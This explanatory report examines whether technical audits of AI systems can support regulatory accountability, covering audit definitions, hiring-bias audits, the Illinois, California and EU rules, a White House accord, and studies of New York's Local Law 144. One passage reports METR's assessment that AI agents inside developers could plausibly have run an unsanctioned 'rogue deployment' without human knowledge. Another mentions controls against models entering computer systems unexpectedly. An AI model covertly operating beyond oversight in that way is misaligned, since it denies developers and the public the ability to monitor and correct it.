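# Whether technical audits of AI systems can support regulatory accountability

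## What is an AI audit, and what does a regulator need from one?

An AI audit is an independent check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. It is meant to help others hold that organisation to account. The name comes from finance, where outside accountants examine a company's books so that shareholders need not rely on the directors' word. Regulators are interested in AI audits for a similar reason. A company that builds or uses an AI system usually knows far more about it than regulators do, and a skilled auditor can pass some of that knowledge on to them.

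In a technical audit, the auditor mainly tests how the system behaves or inspects its data, code or internal workings. Other audits consist largely of reading policies and interviewing staff. Many people use the word "audit" more broadly still. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), published by four British regulators working together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), applies it to almost any assessment of an algorithm. Deciding what a regulator can rely on requires a stricter definition, because several related activities produce documents that look much like audit reports.

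An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes fuller reporting of such tests, uses the term for the assessment that someone runs on the model during an audit. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks), a red-teaming exercise (testers trying to provoke bad behaviour) or a study of how much a model helps people with a task. None of these includes a pass mark, so an auditor also needs a criterion for judging the result. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) says that without standards "we have advice, not assurance". Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women. The evaluation gives the ratio of the two rates, 0.6. The auditor could judge that ratio by the four-fifths rule of thumb in American employment practice, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

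An audit may be followed by certification, in which an approved body states that a system meets a standard. The company can show that statement to customers or officials. But an auditor can also report a list of faults without certifying anything. An impact assessment usually comes earlier, when the people building or buying a system write down whom it might harm. Much of it is prediction, because the system may not yet have users.

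A regulator's own inspection differs from an audit mainly in the legal powers behind it. Australia's competition authority inspected the algorithms of Trivago, a hotel-comparison site, and found that they favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Britain's competition regulator can demand data and code and compel people to attend interviews. A private auditor has only the access that a contract or statute provides.

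### From hiring studies to general-purpose models

The audit method is older than AI. To measure discrimination, social scientists sent employers identical job applications under different names, or sent landlords pairs of testers who differed clearly in only one respect, such as ethnicity, and compared the responses. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces algorithm auditing to a 2014 proposal by Sandvig and colleagues to apply the same idea to software. Researchers would read the code where they could. Otherwise, they would have real or simulated users interact with the system and record how it treated them.

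Two audits in this tradition became standard references. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and reported racial bias in its results. Two years later, "Gender Shades", by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of people with a wide range of skin types. The software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women more often than that of any other group. Both teams were outsiders studying systems already in use, and neither needed the companies' cooperation.

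Audits of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, have started differently. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, announced AVERI, a non-profit to promote outside audits of the most capable models (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper released with the launch, proposes that third parties verify developers' safety and security claims and check their systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". According to the paper, auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, and most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have.

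METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, soon got much more access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason through a task. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents working inside these companies could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates without any human knowing, and they plausibly had a motive to do so. ProPublica could publish whether or not the maker of COMPAS cooperated. METR was somewhat less independent, because it could not have examined unreleased models without the consent of the companies that owned them.

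### Who does the auditing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), sort auditors by how closely they are tied to the company whose system they audit. Internal auditors work for the company, ideally in a different team from the one that built the system. American banking supervisors suggested this separation in SR 11-7, their guidance on the models that banks use. Internal auditors can see every component and can intervene before release. Their weakness is credibility, because outsiders rarely learn the results and do not regard such audits as independent (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025).

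A company can also commission an outside auditor. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook hired Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace to examine its civil rights record. Some auditors work without an invitation from the company. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal created 100 bots to watch TikTok videos so that its reporters could see what the app's algorithm learned about each bot and recommended in response.

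The labels for these auditors vary, which causes confusion. The German Marshall Fund paper calls a hired outsider a second-party auditor, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, reserves "third-party" for people with no contractual tie to the organisation they audit. Brundage and colleagues count hired outsiders as third parties too. The wider sense of "third-party" covers any auditor from outside the organisation, whether hired by it, appointed by a regulator or uninvited. This sense fits the laws better. For instance, the Ada Lovelace Institute explains that New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of their automated hiring tools.

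### Why a measurement is not yet accountability

Kun and others who write about accountable AI use a definition of accountability from the study of European government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relation in which one party (the actor) must explain and justify its conduct to another (the forum). The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. With AI, the actor is the company that develops or deploys the system, since fining a model would serve no purpose, and the forum is typically a regulator or a court. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

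A measurement alone provides none of this. The hiring tool's ratio of 0.6 could stay on a website for years without anyone having to explain it. Even a full audit only gives the forum information to act on. Similarly, Bovens observes that many public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but cannot enforce them, so parliament has to put pressure on ministers.

Facebook's civil rights audit was harshly critical, but nobody could require the company to act on it. In an 89-page report in July 2020, Murphy and Cacace called the company's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of their proposals but said Facebook would not make every change.

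"Gender Shades" had no formal power behind it either, but the companies it tested improved their systems. A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found that all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, as the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) recounts. Raji and Buolamwini thought it mattered that the audit had named the companies and tested competitors side by side. Publicity can therefore sometimes create consequences that an auditor has no power to impose. It probably helped that the fault was measured by one number that engineers could improve, which was hardly true of Facebook's decisions about political speech.

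A weak audit can also leave the public worse off than no audit. Goodman and Trehu use the term audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, for inadequate audits that give false assurance and let companies claim unearned credit. They cite the US Federal Trade Commission, which often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme, measured against the company's own goals. Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which courts ruled against it, including in cases indicating that it had violated federal wiretapping laws. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the scope of their work, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

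### How heavily a regulator can lean on an audit

The same report can carry very different weight depending on its legal role. It carries less when the regulator treats it as one piece of evidence among several. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can commission a report from a "skilled person" and read it alongside documents, interviews and the results of its own visits. If the report is wrong, the other evidence may expose the error.

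A presumption of compliance is a bigger step. The DRCF describes how this works with technical standards. When regulators designate a standard, a company that meets it can be presumed to conform with the regulation's essential requirements. A clean audit could create the same presumption, and the regulator would then have to find whatever the auditor had missed.

Lawmakers can go further and offer audited companies immunity from liability. Goodman and Trehu (2023), in *Algorithmic Auditing*, list this immunity among the benefits for which an audit can be a prerequisite. A milder version lets a company use the audit as evidence in court that it took reasonable care. Either benefit gives companies more reason to open their files. But with full immunity, someone who was harmed by the system and had no say in the audit could lose a claim over a fault the auditor missed.

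At the extreme, an audit replaces the regulator's own inspection. Brundage and colleagues favour moving in this direction, with private auditors under public oversight, because most governments struggle to recruit and keep people who understand the newest models. They also warn against excessive deference, citing the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose maker had done much of its own certification work. The DRCF calls delegated oversight a weaker form of regulation, but one that a regulator might accept to cover more systems than its own staff could. Its members lean towards using third-party audits to complement their own assessments. Some critics argue that audits can displace stronger measures altogether.

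### Five tests

Five things have to go right before an audit leads to the correction of a fault in an AI system, however much weight the regulator gives the audit. A failure in any one of them prevents the correction, even if the other four go well. For example, if each went right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of faults would lead to action (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The more the regulator relies on the audit, the less likely something else is to catch the remaining faults.

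*The audit must cover the risk that the law is about.* Finding that a system treats men and women alike does not show that it is free of other kinds of discrimination, or that it is safe. Readers can easily mistake a clean report for a verdict on the whole system. Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap, because the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which is more than auditors promise.

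*The auditor must be able to detect a problem that is there.* This depends partly on access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can look inside the model. Even so, the DRCF points out that the only way to know exactly what a machine-learning system will do in every circumstance is to try every possible input, which nobody can do. It is therefore much easier to defend a finding that a fault exists than a finding that none does. ProPublica had to demonstrate a disparity in one tool's results, but an auditor who wants to clear such a tool must have searched hard enough that a serious fault would probably have turned up.

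*An audit's result must still hold when someone relies on it.* Companies retrain some models weekly or daily, so a bias can appear a month after an audit found none. Models that learn on users' own devices come to behave differently from one another, so an audit of one may not apply to the others. A certificate covers only the uses that the auditor considered.

*The auditor must be willing and free to report the problem.* The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, reports that OpenAI had the final say over which parts of outside evaluators' reports went into its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Financial dependence on a client can limit what an auditor reports, as a contract can. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts concealed fraud, as warnings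 of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

*The audit report must lead to action.* People the DRCF consulted said that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because those affected have no means of redress. Regulators can partly address this by using their enforcement powers when an audit identifies harm and by making it easier for the public to report harms directly.

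## What do current laws require auditors to check?

Illinois is the only US state with a law requiring the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor, and that requirement takes effect in 2028. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires audits of hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them for large online platforms. Other legislators have set rules for auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, or have left developers to check their own systems. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will bring in auditors voluntarily. The wording of each measure determines which faults an auditor must look for.

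### Illinois: an audit against the company's own framework

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, which requires an annual audit. California and New York already had transparency and reporting rules for large developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Cooley, contrasts the independent verification in SB 315 with the earlier laws' reliance on developers' own reports.

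The Illinois General Assembly's enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that built an equally capable model without exceeding the computing threshold would be exempt, whatever its revenue.

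The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a chatbot that discriminates against job applicants or gives one patient dangerous advice.

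From 1 January 2028, each large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" (a safety framework, in this reference's terms). The framework must address ten topics, but the company decides what to promise on each. The topics include how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

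Once a year, an auditor checks whether the company has complied with section 10 of the Act, which contains these duties. The audit does not cover the duties to report serious incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations in general. The framework must include a procedure for responding to incidents, so the auditor would have to check that the company followed it, but not that the company reported incidents to the state on time.

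### How a weak framework passes

Suppose two companies are about to release models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The first has promised in its framework to have outside biologists test every model, and to withhold any model that gives a novice substantial help. It tests its model thoroughly but runs short of time and leaves out the outside biologists. The second has promised that a senior manager will consider the results of whatever tests the company thinks appropriate. It runs a brief quiz, the manager considers the score, and the company releases the model. An auditor could report a deviation at the first company and none at the second, although the second company's model may well be more dangerous.

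The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, and in vaguer terms, because they can be punished for violating their own frameworks. A company may also revise its framework during the year if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Act does not prohibit a company from loosening a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one.

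A framework that ignored one of the ten topics would violate the Act, and competitors, journalists and investors can compare published frameworks. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule may be the auditor's best way to examine substance. If a company announces that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, an auditor checking compliance with section 10 has grounds to ask whether that is true, though the auditor has less to check when a company says little.

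Checking a company against its own framework has some value, because outsiders can read the framework but cannot see whether staff ran the tests it describes. Legislators also avoid having to write technical thresholds into a statute and amend them every few months. But a clean report would show only that the company substantially followed its framework, not that the framework was good enough, and the Act does not require any official to approve a framework before it takes effect.

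### What the Illinois auditor does, and who sees the result

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not name any or set up a licensing scheme.

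Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require them to read the files on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act does not expressly require auditors to test a model, and it is debatable whether "materials" includes the model itself. An auditor could arguably meet the requirement by reading the company's test records and assessing its management, without sending the model a prompt. Such an audit would not be a technical audit, even though its subject is a technical risk.

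The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. The report must disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

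The audited company redacts the report itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Illinois legislation lets officials who ask for access see the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copies officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the audit provisions do not clearly entitle them to one. A regulator could therefore end up relying on a report whose most important pages the company had redacted.

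Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to hire an auditor, publish the report, or follow the framework. An unfavorable report triggers no penalty by itself, but it would alert the attorney general to a possible case. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share.

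The Illinois agency can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its incident-reporting and audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets them, and violates the Act if it fails to meet them.

### California, Virginia and New York: no duty to hire an auditor

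California has started by regulating AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored one of them, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments of AI safety risks in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer or deployer to undergo an audit.

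Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show that they are competent and submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether each applicant is independent of the companies it assesses, and must decide when to suspend or remove an organisation, for example over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency. Once designated, each organisation reports annually to the agency and the legislature, mainly on its own methods, funding and governance rather than on the companies it has audited.

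California's SB 813 also covers the use of audits in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case, so the audited company gets some legal benefit but no immunity.

The companion law creates a public register of AI auditors, which the agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate an auditor, remove it from the register or refer it to the attorney general. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards.

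SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. One such law, California's SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. A covered audit could therefore run into the same problem as in Illinois, with a reputable, registered auditor confirming that a developer had followed an undemanding framework. From 2029, companies that commission a covered audit will have to use a registered auditor, but neither of the new laws requires them to commission one.

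Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a bill, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects legislators to take up a licensing bill in early 2027. HB 797 itself imposes no audit requirement on developers.

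New York considered requiring audits before Illinois did. An early version of its RAISE Act, on the safety of frontier models, would have required large developers to commission an independent audit every year, but legislators removed the clause before the bill became law in December 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither New York nor California law has an equivalent of the Illinois audit. Developers in New York still have to disclose how they manage severe risks, but the Act does not require them to hire an outsider to check the disclosures.

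### The EU AI Act: when developers may check themselves

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets common requirements for "high-risk" systems, so developers cannot write their own criteria as they can in Illinois. The requirements cover areas such as the quality of training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must establish that it meets these requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For most of these systems the developer does the assessment itself, so there is no audit.

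Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can be high-risk. Developers assess their own systems in seven of them: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and elections. For example, the developer of a tool that ranks job applicants reviews its own quality-management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The developer must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system, but the Act requires no annual check.

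The eighth area is biometrics, which includes systems that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. Developers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant European technical standards, or specifications that the European Commission has issued in their place. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority carries out this assessment instead.

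AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, but only if EU product law already requires an outside assessment of that product. The assessor then checks the AI requirements as part of the same procedure. As a result, outside assessors will check some medical device software but not software that decides who gets a job interview. This difference comes largely from how Europe already regulated products, and it is a poor guide to how much harm a system could do.

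A notified body that assesses a biometric system has stronger powers than an Illinois auditor. It examines the developer's documentation and quality-management system, and it must run adequate tests of its own if the developer's tests do not satisfy it. It also audits the quality-management system periodically after the first assessment. Its certificates last up to four years for systems listed in Annex III. Developers who assess themselves keep their documentation for ten years in case a national authority asks for it. A developer that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

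These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Act originally set them to apply to the Annex III systems from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but they do not have to hire an outside auditor. Cooley therefore groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws, as rules under which developers mainly assess and disclose their own risks.

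### A pledge: the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement. The companies promised "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Each company also agreed to set up a board committee to evaluate its internal and external auditors' reports.

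Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the commitments, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing them. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably apply. The controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models (whether they behave as their developers intend)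 in critical areas, and in particular to stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That danger is real, but much narrower than the list of catastrophic risks in Illinois.

The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. If an auditor finds that the controls have failed, only a committee of the company's own board has a clear duty to consider the finding. In Bovens's terms, the committee is a forum that can question the company's managers, but it is part of the company, and no outside authority has promised any consequences. The accord also does not look like a ready substitute for the Illinois audit, since Illinois would accept only a federal document that requires equivalent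 audits.

### Proposals in Congress

Duball reported in September that Trump opposes federal legislation on AI developers and that Congress has reached an impasse. Two Senate bills take different approaches to auditing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Department of Energy run a programme in which government testers examine advanced models. Developers could not release a model without taking part, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The VET AI Act, from John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines that give private auditors a common method, but companies could still decline to use those auditors.

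The table separates the measures by legal status. For an enacted law with a later start date, it gives the date the relevant duty begins.

| Status | Measure | Who is checked | Against what | By whom and how often | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted law | Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Section 10 of the Act, including the company's own framework | Auditor hired by the company, yearly | State officials and the public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
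| Enacted law | California SB 813 and AB 1405 (register by 2029) | Companies that choose an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditor, no set frequency | The audited company | Removal of the auditor from the register, and referral for enforcement |
| Enacted law | Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | A study of auditor licensing | No auditor | Legislators receive the study | None for developers |
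| Enacted law | New York RAISE Act | Nobody, after removal of the audit clause | No audit criterion | No auditor | No audit report | None for lacking an audit |
| Enacted law | EU AI Act, most Annex III systems (from December 2027) | High-risk systems, such as hiring tools | Requirements set by the Act | The developer, before sale and after substantial changes | National authorities on request | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
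| Enacted law | EU AI Act, some biometric systems (from December 2027) and regulated products (from August 2028) | High-risk systems that need outside assessment | Requirements set by the Act | Usually a notified body, before sale and periodically | The developer and the authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Pledge | White House accord (auditors hired by 31 December 2026) | Six signatory companies | The company's internal controls | External auditor, no completion date | A committee of the company's board | None |
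| Proposal | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of advanced models | Federal tests | Department of Energy, before release | The federal government | No upper limit; at least $1 million a day |
| Proposal | VET AI Act | Companies that volunteer | Federal guidelines | Internal or outside evaluators | No general duty to publish | None for declining an audit |

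## What happened when governments made audits compulsory?

Most of the audit duties in that table have yet to take effect, but two others have been running long enough for outsiders to read the results. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of any automated hiring tool they use. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with the Act, and the first reports became public in late 2024. Researchers have been able to check New York's audit closely because it is narrow and mostly arithmetic, while the European audit covers much larger questions.

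### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

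The duty falls on employers, although most of them lease the software from a vendor. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) attributes this partly to geography, since a city can regulate the employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. A vendor may still arrange an audit of its own product, and its customers may rely on that audit.

The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. For each group of applicants, the auditor works out what share the tool selected, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, such as Asian women.

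Some tools score every applicant without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The city's rules give the example of an invented tool that rates applicants for "culture fit". Three-quarters of the Hispanic men score above the median but only a quarter of the Asian women do, a ratio of 0.33. Ratios for small groups are unstable. The example includes only 12 Asian women, and if four rather than three had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.44. Auditors may therefore leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing from published reports for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

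A ratio of 0.75 falls below the four-fifths rule of thumb, but this has no consequence under Local Law 144. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers need not take any particular action in response to a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Because the law sets no criterion for judging the ratio, this kind of "bias audit" is closer to a published evaluation than to an audit in the strict sense.

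The ratio also leaves out much of what people mean by a fair hiring tool. It covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and it does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. That question matters for any screening device under American civil rights law, as Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Given enough applicants, a useless program that picked them by lottery would score close to 1.0.

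Using the median causes another problem for scoring tools, because few employers interview the top half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.11.

### How pooling can hide bias

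The city lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. The combined figures can look fair even when the results at each employer do not:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.4 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.4 |
| Both together | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both employers could publish the 1.0, which would tell a woman thinking of applying to employer A nothing about how the tool treats women there. One tool could plausibly produce such different results because employers choose their own cut-off scores and use the tool to fill different jobs. The city's guidance does not require the pooled data to come from the same type of job.

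Pooling can also produce the opposite error. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply to one employer, which selects half of each group, and 20 men and 80 women apply to another, which selects a tenth of each group. Together, the employers select 42 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.43, because most of the women applied to the more selective employer.

There is a reasonable case for letting employers rely on audits that use pooled data. A small employer may hire too few people in a year for its own ratios to be informative, and an employer adopting a tool for the first time has no data of its own. The rules require any employer that has already used the tool to contribute its data before relying on a pooled audit. But they set no minimum share, so an employer's records may be only a small fraction of the pooled data.

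This has made real audits hard to interpret. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer. They also found "silent duplicates", their term for identical results in reports that different organisations had posted. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and these audits seemed likely to share the same underlying analyses. The researchers could not establish why, though pooling data would be one innocent explanation.

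### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might. The students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit (5%) and 12 a notice (4%). The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, restaurants or warehouses.

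The 95% of employers may not all have been breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city defines this narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on the tool's score, 30% on work experience and 30% on education needs an audit, but a competitor that uses the same software and weights the three factors equally does not, because the score no longer outweighs the others. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's view of whether the law covers it.

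Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, may have posted the audit somewhere that a student could not find in half an hour, or may have paid for one and kept it private. Only some of these are violations. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot estimate the compliance rate among employers the law covers.

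Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had started to avoid the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. This effect of the law may not have made hiring fairer, because employers that drop the software go back to human screeners, whose biases no law requires anyone to audit.

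An employer with a bad result also has a reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. A published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the people suing. Staff at audit firms interviewed for a related study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Yet only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. One employer had posted a report with low ratios in two areas and taken it down before the study began.

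Selective publication would explain all of this, but Wright and colleagues caution that they cannot prove it from their data. The employers that commissioned audits may instead have had better tools. Either way, the published ratios are a poor guide to how hiring software in New York treats people in general.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, searched for much longer. Between July 2023 and early November 2024 they collected every audit they could find, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although more than 98% of them use software to track job applications, according to an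 industry report. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because not all tracking software scores or selects candidates and not every use of it falls under the law.

The later study found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, which may be consistent with the results of Wright and colleagues because each audit can report up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If half of all audits had one low ratio among about 20, only 2.5% of the individual ratios would be low, which is close to the earlier figure. The later study also covered more audits and a longer period. All the low ratios came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not from comparing men and women overall.

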